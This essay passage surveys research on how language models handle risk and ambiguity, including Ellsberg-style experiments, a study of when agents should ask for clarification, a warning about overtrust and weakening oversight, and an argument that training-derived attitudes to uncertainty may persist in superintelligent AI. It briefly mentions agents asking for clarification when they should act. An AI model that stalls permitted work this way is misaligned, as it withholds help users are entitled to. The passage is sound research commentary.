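None of the usual decision rules would produce this pattern. In the fund scenario, the gamble's expected value ranges from $60,000 to $300,000. A maxmin agent would take the safe $200,000, and so would an agent with a sharp credence of 0.3 in success, however the choice was worded. The reported gaps also combine the scenarios with known and unknown odds, so they don't measure a separate attitude to ambiguity.

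The six models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not of reasoning models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports more stable behaviour in tasks that included flying a drone and deciding which patients to treat first.

Capability does not seem to push models' preferences towards expected value. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put questions from human psychology experiments to 12 models. Six questions, including an Ellsberg problem, tested preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and the later and larger Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. But on ten questions about forming beliefs, more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly,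 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power improve their beliefs.

Human behavior is a loose standard here. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) finds that people's choices fit expected utility theory equally well whether the odds are known or unknown, though people differ a great deal.

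These experiments reveal little about a superintelligence. The stakes were imaginary, and the models' training data probably included discussions of Ellsberg's urns, so a preference for the known urn may be a memorized answer. All the possible outcomes of drawing from an urn can also be listed, unlike those of releasing a new bacterium. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests nine models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but its gambles have known even odds, so they measure attitudes to risk, not to Knightian uncertainty.

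A model can also recognise that it is uncertain and still do the wrong thing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, study requests that leave the user's preferences unclear. For example, an agent looking for a flat should choose one without asking if it suits every plausible reading of what the user wants, but should ask if each reading favours a different flat. They note that agents may ask for clarification when they should act, or when the request is impossible and the user needs to relax a condition.

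People could also use a cautious model recklessly. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that organisations want help most with problems where mistakes are hard to see. When mistakes go unnoticed, people trust the model too much, oversee it less and use it more widely. When Pilditch wrote, there was little evidence that AI could handle such problems. Models have since caught up with expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months. This gives people better reason to trust models on those questions, but it may also encourage them to trust models on questions spanning decades, where nobody has tested them.

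### Attitudes inherited from training

A superintelligence might outgrow some habits of today's models, but DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't assume it would outgrow their most basic attitudes to uncertainty, such as views on whether credences should be sharp, which priors are reasonable and how to allow for possibilities it hasn't thought of. These attitudes help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, so an AI can't simply test them by counting its mistakes.

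An AI could defend its way of forming beliefs by pointing to excellent Brier scores in many fields. DiGiovanni answers that the AI would still need a reason to rely on those methods in an unfamiliar situation, and the scores do not provide one. Reflection may not settle the matter either, because the AI would judge any new principle by standards it already had. Some of those standards would come from its training, and it could pass them on to the systems it builds. DiGiovanni leaves open how far an AI that is capable and well behaved where people can check it would also share the attitudes they would endorse where they cannot.

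Arguments about Dutch books and wasted opportunities would push different AIs somewhat towards agreement, but they are compatible with many priors and several decision rules. Two superintelligences with the same data and the same concern for the sea could therefore forecast the weather equally well and still disagree about the bacterium. One might have learned to act on its best estimate, and the other to guard against the worst case. Running the trial would soon lead them to agree about whether the bacterium was safe, but if they had to decide without it, their training might determine whether they released it.
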